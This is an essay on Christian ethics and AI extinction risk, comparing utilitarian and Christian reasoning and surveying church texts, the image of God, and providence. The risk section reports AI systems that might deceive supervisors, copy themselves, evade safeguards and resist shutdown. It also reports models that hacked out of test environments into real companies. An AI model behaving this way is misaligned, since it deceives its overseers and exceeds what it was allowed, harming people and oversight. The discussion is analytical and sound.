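# Christian ethics and artificial intelligence: AI risk, human dignity and the priority of human survival

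## The basics of AI risk, Christian ethics and utilitarianism

Christian ethics is the study of how people ought to act, given what Christians believe about God and human beings. In 2019, American evangelicals published a formal statement applying it to artificial intelligence (AI), and other churches followed. Much of their early work concerned privacy, employment, weapons and the difference between people and machines. Christians now also face the harder question of whether a company may build an AI that its own staff think could kill everyone.

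In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers intend), publicly agreed with him. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team and was writing in a personal capacity, said that companies build AI despite the risk because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

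A utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one with the greatest total expected welfare, would begin by comparing the risk of catastrophe if a careful company builds powerful AI with the risk if it stops while its rivals continue. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 10 percent if the company stays in the race and 15 percent if it withdraws. Then building may be right, and perhaps even a duty. A Christian would usually begin with the act and the people exposed to it, and ask whether anyone has the authority to risk every human life when most of those people have not agreed and cannot refuse. The Christian would also ask whether the builders have taken the care that such a danger demands, and whether a rival's expected wrongdoing excuses their own part. Probabilities matter here too, since recklessness is wrong, but they do not settle the matter alone. The two may well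 reach the same verdict. A utilitarian who thought that one company's withdrawal would make the others halt would also tell it to stop. But the utilitarian would change that advice if the forecast changed, while the Christian might still tell the company to stop.

### The risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. AI could lead to extinction by several routes, some of which could also lead to outcomes short of extinction.

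Hubinger worries most about loss of control, in which a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend and they cannot correct it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a system that might lie to its supervisors, copy itself, evade its safeguards and resist being shut down. The worst version starts with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which do the next round faster, until no human can follow or contain the process. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects that superintelligence without better alignment would mean permanent loss of control, in which case "most people could die". Humanity might instead survive under machines that it no longer governs, which would still be an existential catastrophe on the definition above.

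Misuse is a risk even when an AI system obeys its user. Someone with murderous aims could use a capable system to design a biological weapon or cripple a country's essential infrastructure. Alignment in the narrow sense does not help here, and may hurt, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a terrorist wants.

War is another route. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, warned that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage and could set off an arms race. Concentration of power is less violent and gets less attention. A company, government or army might use AI to gain control over everyone else that nobody could later check. If that control were permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe even if no one died.

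The distinction between the routes matters morally to a Christian in a way it does not to a utilitarian. The poisoner intends the deaths, while the engineer whose system escapes control almost certainly does not. Christian ethics has long treated intended and negligent deaths as different wrongs, even when the same number of people die.

In late 2026 leading AI systems can work with little supervision, produce new mathematics, break into computer networks and speed up AI research itself. Marks pointed to models from several developers that had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked to. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents, but on August 28 OpenAI began to train a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time. Fox Business'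 *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes Hubinger as calling the risk from present models low. He fears superintelligence arising from self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had thought.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of the field, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. These estimates cover different outcomes, since Hubinger's is for the death of everyone within ten years and Amodei's is for a much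 vaguer kind of disaster. Unlike accident rates, they are not based on past cases, because there are no past superintelligences to count. Axios notes that inside an AI laboratory "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and compares the warnings to those of a Boeing safety chief who gives one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. The comparison is, if anything, too kind to the AI companies, because people can choose not to fly but cannot opt out of the risk of extinction from AI.

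Some critics suspect that the warnings are a sales tactic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports their argument that talk of terrible power raises a company's valuation and invites regulation that would favour the leading firms. The suspicion is reasonable, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, but it does not explain very much. Coxon gave up his job, the 2022 survey came well before the planned share sales, and in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Outsiders cannot validate the warnings, as the Axios journalists concede, but they can establish that many of the people doing the work believe them. This is enough to raise the moral question, because people are answerable for the dangers they believe they are creating.

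### Utilitarianism, expected value and longtermism

Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill gave utilitarianism its classic form in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It judges an act by its effects on welfare, and everyone's welfare counts equally, a stranger's as much as one's own child's. The best act is the one with the highest total of gains minus losses.

Since nobody knows the results in advance, utilitarians work with expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a health service might be able to afford only one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 100 people. The second has a 60 percent chance of saving 200 and a 40 percent chance of saving nobody, so its expected value is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 0 = 120 lives. By this measure the second programme is the better choice, even though it may well save nobody.

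The same arithmetic applies to the AI company. Call the risk of catastrophe *p* if the company builds and *q* if it holds back while others continue. Let *L* be the size of the loss, and *b* whatever other net benefit comes from the company's taking part. Building has the higher expected value when

(*q* − *p*) × *L* + *b* > 0.

Because *L* is so large, the result depends almost entirely on whether *q* is greater than *p*. With the invented figures above, the difference of five percentage points, applied to some eight billion people now alive, comes to 400 million lives in expectation. If the company is mistaken, and its presence speeds up the race so that *p* is larger, the same calculation counts just as heavily against the project. So the utilitarian case depends on an estimate that is very hard to check, and the people best placed to make it have a great deal of money at stake. Utilitarians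 know this, and some would discount the company's estimate for that reason.

Many utilitarians also favour strict rules. A rule utilitarian asks which rules would have the best results if people generally followed them, and might conclude that no private company should ever run such a risk, whatever its own calculations. Rule utilitarians still justify these rules by their results, whereas some Christians believe in absolute norms, which no good result can override, such as the prohibition on killing the innocent.

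Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. People often hold it alongside utilitarianism, but they can hold either view without the other. A utilitarian may doubt that anyone can predictably affect the far future, and a Christian may feel strong obligations to later generations without adding up their welfare. There is a separate dispute over how much weight the possible size of that future should carry. People can fear AI without settling that dispute, because Hubinger's ten years fall within the expected lifetimes of most people now living.

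### What Christian ethics draws on

Christians reason from several sources, and a good part of their disagreement comes from the weight they give to each.

Nearly all of them give Scripture the highest standing. The Bible contains nothing on computers, so Christians argue from its general commands, such as those against murder and for love of neighbour, and from its account of what people are. According to Genesis 1:27, God made humans in his image. Christians usually base human dignity on this, meaning the equal worth every human being has by nature, whatever they can do. *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, a resolution of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, is a clear example of this method. Its opening premises rest on verses from Genesis, Deuteronomy, Matthew and Romans, and the delegates affirmed that God's "unchanging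 Word is more than sufficient" for the ethical challenges that AI may bring.

Tradition is the teaching that the church has since built up through its councils, theologians and saints. Catholics and Orthodox regard it as a guide to what scripture means, while Protestants respect it but believe scripture can correct it. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* reflects the Catholic view. It cites the Bible throughout, but its more than 200 notes also cite Augustine, Bonaventure, Thomas Aquinas, many popes and Aristotle, who was not a Christian.

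Catholic moralists draw on Aristotle because they trust reason to find moral truth without revelation. Natural law is their name for the moral norms that people can discover by reasoning about the purposes built into human nature. People naturally seek to stay alive, raise children, know the truth and live in society, so these are goods that an act should respect. Such arguments are useful in AI policy because a Christian can make them to an atheist engineer. Many Protestants are warier of them because they believe sin clouds human reason as well as conduct.

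Virtue ethics focuses on the person more than the act. Prudence, justice, courage and temperance are stable habits of choosing well, and Christians add faith, hope and love. Coxon raised a question of this sort when he asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'". Whether it would be cowardly to stay or irresponsible to leave is a question about character, and it has an answer even if one engineer's departure would not change the odds.

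Conscience is a person's own judgment that a particular act is right or wrong. Christian moralists generally hold that people must follow their conscience, but that it can be mistaken, so they have a duty to inform it. Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but one resigned and the other stayed, saying he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Both may have acted in good conscience, but that alone does not show that both judged correctly.

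Some Christian thinkers have held views close to utilitarianism. William Paley, an eighteenth-century Anglican clergyman, taught that God wills human happiness and that acts are right when they promote it. In the 1960s Joseph Fletcher, then an Episcopal priest, argued that love may require a Christian to break any moral rule. Most church teaching disagrees with them, and "Christian" below usually refers to that majority view.

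### The authority of church texts

Christian texts carry different degrees of authority, even within the Catholic Church, which has the most centralised system. Commentators on AI often overlook these differences when they quote "the Church".

An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope teaches the whole church. Popes very rarely use encyclicals to issue infallible definitions, the small class of teachings that Catholics believe are protected from error, but encyclicals still carry considerable authority. The Second Vatican Council's *Lumen Gentium* (1964) asks Catholics to give religious assent of mind and will to the pope's authentic teaching even when he defines nothing infallibly. Catholics are to judge how firmly he means a teaching by the kind of document, how often he repeats the point and how he expresses it.

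A note from a Vatican department ranks lower. Pope Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova* and ordered its publication, which gives it a share in papal authority, but it remains the act of the two departments whose heads signed it. Authority also varies within a single document. Church authorities claim special competence in morals, which includes the teaching that nobody may kill the innocent. Their judgment about which AI danger is the most pressing relies on facts that may change within a year, and a Catholic with good evidence may disagree with it.

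Remarks to journalists have the least weight. On 28 September 2026, on a flight home from France, a reporter asked Pope Leo XIV whether he worried that AI might pose catastrophic risks or even wipe out humanity. He answered that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. Headlines emphasized different parts of this answer. ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) contrasted the pope's view with President Trump's description of the fears as a "hoax". Mares's *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears* (2026) led with the pope's calm. Both are accurate. The remark is not doctrine, but it is fair evidence of how the pope sees the matter.

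Orthodox Christianity is a family of self-governing churches with no equivalent of the pope. A patriarch or other chief bishop governs each church with a synod, or council, of bishops. The Patriarch of Constantinople holds the first place of honour but cannot legislate for the other churches. A patriarch's speech on AI may therefore carry moral weight without binding Christians in other Orthodox churches.

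Evangelicals, Protestants who stress personal conversion and the supreme authority of the Bible, have no central teaching office either. Their joint statements bind only those who accept them. Southern Baptists vote on resolutions at their annual meeting, but a former head of the denomination's ethics commission explained in The Christian Post (2023) that these resolutions do not bind the conscience of any individual or entity. He called them a serious indicator of consensus at a given time, and outsiders should read them that way.

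The main church texts on AI are these:

- 11 April 2019: *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. The Southern Baptists' Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission released these 12 articles on human responsibility for AI. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) counted about 65 initial endorsers, among them pastors, professors and the denomination's president.
- June 2023: *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, the Southern Baptist resolution, which delegates adopted in New Orleans.
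- 28 January 2025: *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican departments' comparison of artificial and human intelligence, with guidance on particular uses.
- May 2026: *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on safeguarding the human person. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) records that he signed it on 15 May, and the notice itself is dated 25 May.

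That signature fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers, which began the body of papal and conciliar teaching on society known as Catholic social teaching. Lifeway (2026), the Southern Baptists' publishing house, calls the 2019 text the first faith-based statement on AI ethics and the 2023 resolution the first by a denomination. Lifeway has since published its own *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), which advises ministers on matters such as sermons and privacy. All of these texts appeared before the staff warnings of September 2026, so none of them responds directly to a company whose own researchers give odds on human extinction, and applying them to that case takes further argument.

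### The order of the questions

The argument has to start with who has human dignity and whether an AI could have it, because the prohibition on killing protects those who do. The next question concerns providence, God's care for and government of the world and its history. If God would never let humanity destroy itself, extinction is not a practical concern. If he might allow it, Christians need to decide how much human survival matters, given their eschatology, the teaching on the end of history and what lies beyond it.

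Survival might matter enormously and still not justify everything, so the limits on what people may do to secure it need separate treatment. Judaism, Islam and Buddhism rank the saving of life in their own ways, and comparing them with Christianity helps to show which Christian answers are distinctive. People can judge whether the company may go ahead only after settling those limits. They must also weigh extinction against other harms, including poverty, lost work, falsehood and war, before deciding whether governments should slow AI, stop it or speed it up. If development continues under any of these policies, somebody must choose the morality that developers train the machines to follow.

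## Deciding who has human dignity, and whether an AI can

Human dignity by definition belongs to humans, but an AI might have comparable worth. Philosophers call this wider property moral status. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that people can wrong it as well as damage it. Whether an AI has moral status affects what people owe to the systems they build. It also affects how bad human extinction would be, because if machines could have everything that makes humans precious, some people would see them as humanity's successors.

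### Three readings of the image of God

Genesis does not explain what the image of God is. Noreen Herzfeld (2002), in *Creating in Our Own Image*, sorted the many interpretations into three groups. Some theologians identify the image with a capacity, usually reason. Others identify it with the task of governing and caring for the earth on God's behalf, and a third group identifies it with a relationship to God and other people. Each interpretation is hard to apply to a human who lacks the relevant feature, such as a newborn or a patient in a coma, and to an AI that appears to have it.

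The oldest answer is that humans bear God's image because they can reason. Greek philosophers thought reason the most godlike human faculty, and most Christian writers up to the Reformation connected the image with it in some way. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, held that only intellectual creatures bear God's image. The traditional reply to the objection that newborns cannot reason is that the image belongs to a rational nature, which newborns have but have not yet begun to use. Coma patients have it too, though injury or illness prevents them from using it. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* likewise describes reason as intrinsic to human nature "whether exercised well or poorly".

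This answer protects the newborn but makes the AI case harder. Aquinas believed that angels, who are intellectual creatures without bodies, also bear the image of God. His followers therefore cannot dismiss an AI merely because it is not human or has no body. They have to argue that it has no intellect. One argument comes from Aristotle, on whom Aquinas drew heavily. A living thing has a nature, an inner source of growth and activity directed to its own good, while a bed has only the arrangement that a carpenter gave to the wood. On this view an AI, however elaborate, is like the bed. Critics reply that people learn the nature of a thing from what it does, so ruling out an AI's behaviour as evidence from the start assumes the conclusion.

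The capacity reading has also lost support among theologians because, as Marius Dorobantu (2022) notes in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, scientists have found in other animals, at least partly, most of the mental abilities once thought unique to humans. Many biblical scholars now prefer the reading based on a task. Gerhard von Rad, a German scholar of the Old Testament, compared humans to the statues that ancient kings put up in provinces where they did not appear in person. In his comparison, humans represent God's rule as the statues represented the king's.

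A newborn governs nothing but can still represent God. A statue likewise does nothing, yet it represents the king because he put it there. AI is a more awkward case. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make AI risk a public issue, described a possible "sovereign", a system with an open-ended mandate to govern the world. Dorobantu, with factory farming and climate change in mind, grants that such a system might look after creation better than people have. If being the image of God meant competent stewardship, the system would then be a better image than humans are.

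Dorobantu's reply draws on Dumitru Stăniloae, a Romanian Orthodox theologian who thought of human work as priestly. In his view, people are to raise the world to God so that they can meet him in it, and an efficient administrator does not do that. This saves the reading, but an observer could no longer check whether anyone is carrying out the human task. It seems simpler to say that humans hold their office because God appointed them. A king's deputy remains the deputy until the king dismisses him, even if he does the job badly and a stranger could do it better.

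The Swiss Protestant theologian Karl Barth rejected both approaches. According to Herzfeld, he located the image of God in people's standing before God as a counterpart whom God can address and who can answer, not in anything they are or do. Barth read the plural in "Let us make humankind" as a sign that God is himself a relationship, the Trinity, and "male and female he created them" as evidence that people exist for one another. This reading is hardest to apply to a person whom nobody loves, or someone with advanced dementia who no longer recognises anyone. If the image depended on human relationships alone, loneliness would erode it. Barth put the relationship with God first, so his followers can answer that God still remembers the person with dementia.

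Many people already seek companionship from chatbots, and defenders of the relational reading have to explain why such companionship is not enough. In *The Artifice of Intelligence* (2023), Herzfeld uses Barth's four marks of a real encounter: to look the other in the eye, to speak and listen, to help, and to do so gladly. She applies them to AI under the headings of embodiment, communication, agency and emotion. The marks are useful for judging what a chatbot can offer a lonely person, but they would be a terrible test of who has dignity, since a blind and paralysed man with severe depression would fail most of them.

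Dorobantu emphasizes vulnerability. People form deep relationships because they are mortal, need one another and can get hurt, and Christians believe that God accepted the same condition in Jesus. An AI with backup copies on several computers risks very little. He adds that an AI would be too coldly rational to fall in love. That description fits a chess program much better than today's language models, which learn from human writing and readily imitate its warmth. The argument from vulnerability is better, but it depends on how the AI is built. A company could build a single system with no backup, and its fragility would hardly make it an image of God.

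Amo Usanos and Farrugia (2026) explain in *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age* that the Greek-speaking Church Fathers treated "image" and "likeness" in Genesis as two distinct concepts, although the Hebrew has two parallel phrases. Orthodox theology usually teaches that every human has the image as a gift and grows into the likeness through a holy life. Reason, stewardship and love are then ways of growing into the likeness, and nobody has to display them to have human dignity.

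Ximian Xu's *The Imago Dei* (2026) combines the readings of the image of God from a Reformed Protestant perspective. For Xu, the image includes people's history with God, their conduct towards others, and whatever in body and soul moves them to live that way. Xu's previous book, *The Digitalised Image of God* (2025), also uses the term *imago hominis*, the image of the human. The term suits AI well because any likeness AI has to God comes only through its likeness to humans.

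### Human and artificial intelligence

*Antiqua et Nova* starts from the word "intelligence". Engineers generally call a system intelligent because of what it can do. The classic example is the Turing test, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. In a human being, according to the Vatican departments, intelligence belongs to the whole person, and they develop this in four steps:

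- Reason includes both step-by-step argument and the direct grasp of a truth, which any argument needs as a starting point.
- The body is part of the person, because spirit and matter form a single human nature. People gain wisdom from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset.
- Relationships shape the mind, since people learn with and through others, and their final purpose is communion with God.
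- Truth attracts the mind beyond what is useful or measurable. People want to know why things are as they are, and this leads them towards God.

AI, by contrast, works on data within a mathematical framework and has no childhood, body or personal history. The departments conclude that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that people should see it as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. It is "a tool, not a person". Only humans are moral agents, who choose freely and are responsible for their choices.

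According to Amo Usanos and Farrugia, Pope Leo XIV treats AI in paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas* as something that imitates human intelligence, and declines to equate the two. In paragraph 98 he acknowledges that it is hard to form a clear concept of what AI is. If the nature of AI is unclear, a confident claim about what it could never become needs independent support.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* mixes empirical claims with metaphysical ones. A new product or experiment could refute the empirical claims, but no test score can settle the metaphysical ones, which concern what kind of thing an AI is.

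| Claim in *Antiqua et Nova* | Type | Effect of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems typically handle specific, limited functions | Empirical | Out of date: a single system can now do mathematics, write software and break into networks |
| AI lacks a physical body | Empirical | Weaker once developers put AI into robots, though a robot's body is not a living one |
| AI cannot currently replicate moral discernment | Mixed | Researchers can test the quality of moral advice, but not whether a conscience lies behind it |
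| No AI can genuinely experience empathy | Metaphysical | None directly, since better imitation is still compatible with feeling nothing |
| A person's worth does not depend on skills | Moral and metaphysical | None |

The things machines cannot yet do have been a poor basis for claiming that humans are unique. In 2002 Herzfeld pointed out that AI had faltered on things a two-year-old does easily, such as recognising a face or understanding a simple story, and that no computer had come close to passing the Turing test. AI has since overcome those limits, and *Antiqua et Nova* concedes that people can no longer take for granted that they will know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine.

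Progress in AI indirectly makes the metaphysical claims somewhat harder to defend. If an AI proves a new theorem and understands nothing, then proving theorems is weaker evidence of understanding than most people had assumed, and those who deny that machines think need some other way to recognise thought. If they appeal to inner experience, they have to admit that they cannot observe it in anyone but themselves. The machine may still understand nothing, but those who say it only imitates now need to argue for that claim.

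A being can have moral status without being a moral agent. Newborns are not responsible for their actions, but people can still wrong them. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) confuses moral status with moral agency. It presents Jewish, Christian and Islamic ethics as agreeing that moral agency requires consciousness, intention and accountability, and concludes that generative AI has no more moral status than a pen or a knife. To show that nobody can wrong an AI, one would have to show that it has no inner life that could go well or badly.

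### Theologians who leave more room

Dorobantu doubts that anyone can yet rule out a machine becoming a self. The hard problem of consciousness, how matter gives rise to conscious experience, remains unsolved. Natural science describes brains as following biological algorithms, so the common objection that AI merely follows algorithms does not clearly separate it from humans. An immaterial soul would set humans apart, but Dorobantu thinks this argument only helps those who accept a strong division between mind and body, which most contemporary philosophers reject. Until the nature of a self is clearer, he writes, "it is not wise to pontificate that machines will never become such selves". He expects any machine self to be very unlike a human one, because its senses, memory, needs and experience of time would all differ.

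Catholics can also reply that no arrangement of chips could produce a human soul, because their church teaches that God creates each one directly. Turing considered this objection in 1950 and suggested that God could give a soul to a machine if he wished. Its builders would then be no more presumptuous than parents, who also provide a home for a soul they do not create. A Catholic can accept that God has this power and still see no reason to think that he uses it. The argument therefore gives Christians grounds to presume that machines have no souls, but does not prove that they could never have them.

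Ilia Delio, an American Franciscan sister, is more welcoming of AI. She follows Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit palaeontologist who believed that evolution moves towards union with God, and sees AI as part of that movement. Jordan Wales, a Catholic theologian, is more concerned about the users. He worries that people who get used to an apparent person who exists only to serve them may come to treat real people the same way, whether or not the machine is conscious.

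### The utilitarian criterion of sentience

Utilitarians usually start with sentience, the capacity to suffer or to enjoy life. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, argues that any sentient being has interests, and that equal interests deserve equal weight whatever the species. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, extended the principle to machines. They argued that if two beings have the same functions and conscious experience, it makes no moral difference that one is made of flesh and the other of silicon. *Artificial Persons* (2026) observes that supporters and sceptics of moral status for AI largely share this focus on sentience, but argues that personhood better captures what is likely to matter about these systems.

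On Singer's view, a human who will never regain consciousness has no experiences left to protect, although the family's feelings still count. An AI that proves theorems but feels nothing likewise has no moral claims, while one that suffers has as strong a claim to relief as a human who suffers equally. Singer and the Vatican thus agree that intelligence alone would not give a machine moral status, so the rise in AI capabilities since 2025 should not by itself persuade either of them that AI has it.

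Singer calls a preference for humans as such "speciesism", a prejudice comparable to racism. He argues that Christians who appeal to a rational nature give some humans credit for abilities they do not have and may never have. Christians answer that equal worth needs a basis that everyone shares equally, and that sentience and self-awareness both come in degrees. Singer accepts much of what follows from this, giving self-awareness great weight in judging how wrong it is to kill and concluding that killing a newborn is not equivalent to killing a person. By the same standard, a self-aware AI could have a stronger claim to life than a newborn.

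Most Christians take that conclusion as proof that the premise is wrong, while Singer takes their reaction as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes. Christians have the better case on equality. If worth depends on abilities that vary, it is hard to see why the cutoff for equal worth should fall exactly where most adults happen to meet it. But Singer is right that species membership, as a bare biological fact, does not explain anyone's worth. Christians must also claim that humans share a nature God made for himself, and a nonbeliever may well not accept that.

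Christians can still learn something from the sentience view. They generally hold that cruelty to animals is wrong, although animals do not bear God's image. If an AI could suffer, tormenting it would be wrong for a similar reason, but its suffering would not make it the equal of a human being. A developer with serious evidence that a system suffers would have a duty to investigate, whatever theologians decide about its soul.

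### A world of machines without humans

Suppose the last humans die peacefully in old age, and machines carry on with science, art and exploration. Has anything been lost, even though nobody was murdered?

Some futurists would consider it right for AI to succeed humanity. *Will AI Be Alive?*, in The New Atlantis, describes leading technologists as trying to build what many call a successor species to the human race. Dorobantu (2021), in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, examines two versions of this hope, in both of which humans help bring a higher intelligence into being. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level by 2029, and that people would merge with it from about 2045 and their hybrid descendants would spread intelligence through the universe. The scientist James Lovelock expected a purely electronic form of life that would think about 10,000 times faster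 than people do. He thought it would probably keep humans around for a while, since living things help to cool the planet, and he compared the humans' situation to a peaceful retirement.

Whether the disappearance of humans would count as an existential catastrophe if flourishing machines remained depends on the definition. *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (Stefan Riedener, 2021) quotes Bostrom's definition, which concerns the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life". The machines might qualify as such life, and if they did, the disappearance of humans would not be an extinction in Bostrom's sense. A definition that mentions human extinction separately would count it as a catastrophe whatever came afterwards.

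For a utilitarian, the answer depends mainly on whether the machines are sentient. If they feel nothing, nothing of value remains, and Bostrom has compared such a world to a Disneyland without children. If they have better and more numerous lives than humans would have had, total welfare is higher, so there is no overall loss under the standard form of utilitarianism. Bostrom and Carl Shulman have discussed digital minds that could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. A utilitarian would still be wise to hesitate, because nobody has a reliable test for machine sentience and a mistake could be permanent.

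Riedener argues on other grounds that Christians should take great care to prevent extinction, but he leaves open whether humans who turned into an AI and left mankind behind would fail in their purpose or fulfil it through their ingenuity. He also asks whether doing so would be a sin of pride, and whether the cosmos might become more valuable with "a more perfect form of reason" in it.

*Magnifica Humanitas* offers an answer to the question of human purpose. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human nature, and posthumanists look beyond the human altogether. Amo Usanos and Farrugia explain that Leo XIV acknowledges the widespread belief that technology can and will surpass human capabilities (paragraph 116). He also accepts part of the transhumanists' starting point, that humans are called to go beyond the boundaries of their own nature (paragraph 127). But he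 says they do this through fulfilment in love, without escaping from reality or despising their limits. In Christian teaching this takes grace, God's free help, which perfects the person who receives it. A successor cannot receive grace on someone else's behalf, any more than a father learns the piano because his daughter becomes a great pianist. Replacing humans, even with something greater, would therefore not fulfil the human calling.

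Whether the charge of pride applies depends on why the machines are made. Leo also writes, in paragraph 111, that innovation can be a way of sharing in God's act of creation, so he does not treat making remarkable machines as presumptuous in itself. Making them so that humanity can cease to exist is different, because it treats human existence as something humans may decide to end.

Riedener's question about the value of the cosmos is harder, particularly for those who identify the image of God with reason. If machines had real intellects, greater than human ones, they would seem to bear the image more fully. But Aquinas believed that angels already have better minds than humans, and he did not think this made humans dispensable. He held that the perfection of the universe depends on a variety of goods, so a higher kind of creature does not make up for the loss of a lower one. Christians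 also believe that God became a human being, not an angel. On these premises, a world of brilliant machines without humans would still lack something God wanted.

The other two readings lead to the same conclusion more directly. If humans hold an office by God's appointment, their machines cannot inherit it without a new appointment. If the image is a relationship, others cannot simply replace the humans in it. Dorobantu adds that Kurzweil and Lovelock confuse spirit with information. In Christian thought, the world becomes spiritual through love between God and people, and he sees no purpose in turning matter into computation without that love. His objection works well against Lovelock's electronic life, but it would be weaker against machines that could love God, if such machines were possible. Even then, they would be an addition to humanity and would not justify its disappearance.

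The merger of humans and machines that Kurzweil describes might happen so gradually that no generation could say when humanity ended. The Vatican's account of body and soul gives some guidance on where that point lies. If the body is part of the person, a digital copy of someone's memories is a record of that person, and the original has still died. A pacemaker or an artificial limb raises no such problem. Implants that take over much of a person's thinking would be harder to judge, and the principle does not settle how much is too much.

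### Resting dignity on performance

The typical error is to base dignity on performance. People who want to replace humanity make this error openly when they assume that a more intelligent being is worth more. If that were true, more intelligent humans would also be worth more than less intelligent ones. *Antiqua et Nova* warns that comparing human and artificial intelligence too closely encourages people to value one another by the work they can do. It names people this standard would exclude, including unborn children, unconscious patients and old people who are suffering.

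Defenders of human uniqueness can also make the mistake of basing dignity on abilities. If a preacher tells a congregation that they matter because no machine can write a poem, that reason already excludes the many members who can't write one, and it fails for everyone once a machine writes a good poem. Replacing poetry with love or vulnerability does not help if the preacher still means something that a person must display. People who make this mistake usually list things that AI cannot do, then replace the list a few years later. A proposed basis for dignity should therefore be checked against the case of a patient with advanced dementia before it is applied to a machine.

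## Deciding whether God would let humanity destroy itself

Many Christians take comfort in the belief that God would never let humanity die out, since he made humans in his image. If they are right, an engineer who puts the probability of human extinction at 10 percent is wrong on theological as well as technical grounds.

### The argument from providence

The argument starts from the Christian belief that God knows everything, can do anything that does not involve a contradiction, and loves what he has made. Christians also believe that he remains active in the world, so he could stop a fatal experiment as easily as anything else.

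God also seems to have promised something like this. In Genesis, after a flood has killed everyone outside Noah's ark, God says he will never again destroy every living creature, and that seedtime and harvest will not cease "while the earth remains" (8:21–22). Christians also believe that God later became human in Jesus and died to redeem humanity. Riedener, who rejects the argument, presents this part of it fairly in saying that the redemption might look futile if God let humanity burn up or wither away two thousand years later.

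Finally, Christians believe that history will end with Christ's return. In the Nicene Creed, which Catholics, Orthodox and most Protestants accept, he will come again to judge the living and the dead. Paul wrote that some believers would still be alive on that day (1 Thessalonians 4:17). If humanity had died out by then, there would be no living people to judge, so it seems that humanity must last until he comes.

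Popular advice on AI sometimes appeals to experience instead. Compelling Truth's *Should Christians be scared of AI?* encourages readers to remember that God "has kept humanity from destroying itself despite its evil bent". It also acknowledges that great harm may lie ahead and recommends discernment. But humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that God would prevent its self-destruction. People had no obvious means of destroying themselves before nuclear weapons, so the relevant record covers about eighty years at most. The record also could not have shown anything but survival, because no one would be left to look back if humanity had destroyed itself.

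### What God promised Noah

The promise to Noah is the most specific evidence, and Christians argued about its scope during the Cold War. In *Noahic Covenant and Nuclear War*, published by Desiring God, the Baptist pastor John Piper concedes that the promise in Genesis 8:21 may exclude only another flood. He thinks the next verse also excludes any cataclysm that would make life unlivable, and that the covenant "seems to rule out universal devastation short of Christ's coming". He does not think this excuses anyone from trying to prevent nuclear war.

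The British theologian Richard Bauckham disagreed about the scope of God's pledge after the flood. In *The Genesis Flood and the Nuclear Holocaust* (1985), he argued that the story was addressed to people who feared the uncontrollable forces of nature. God had held back the waters of chaos at the creation, released them once, and then pledged never to do so again. He did not pledge to stop humans from causing equivalent destruction themselves, a possibility not contemplated in Genesis. The covenant comes with a rule limiting bloodshed (9:6), which God leaves humans to enforce, with no guarantee that they will always succeed. Bauckham adds that God's patience could turn into judgment if God simply left people to the consequences of their actions.

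Bauckham's reading is more convincing, and it matters even more for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear winter would at least interrupt the harvest, but an engineered disease that killed only humans would leave the seasons as they were. It would not destroy "every living creature" either, because the animals, which God's covenant also includes, would survive. The promise still shows that God wants humanity to live, and Bauckham concludes from it that adopting a policy that risks extinction means rejecting the value God sets on people.

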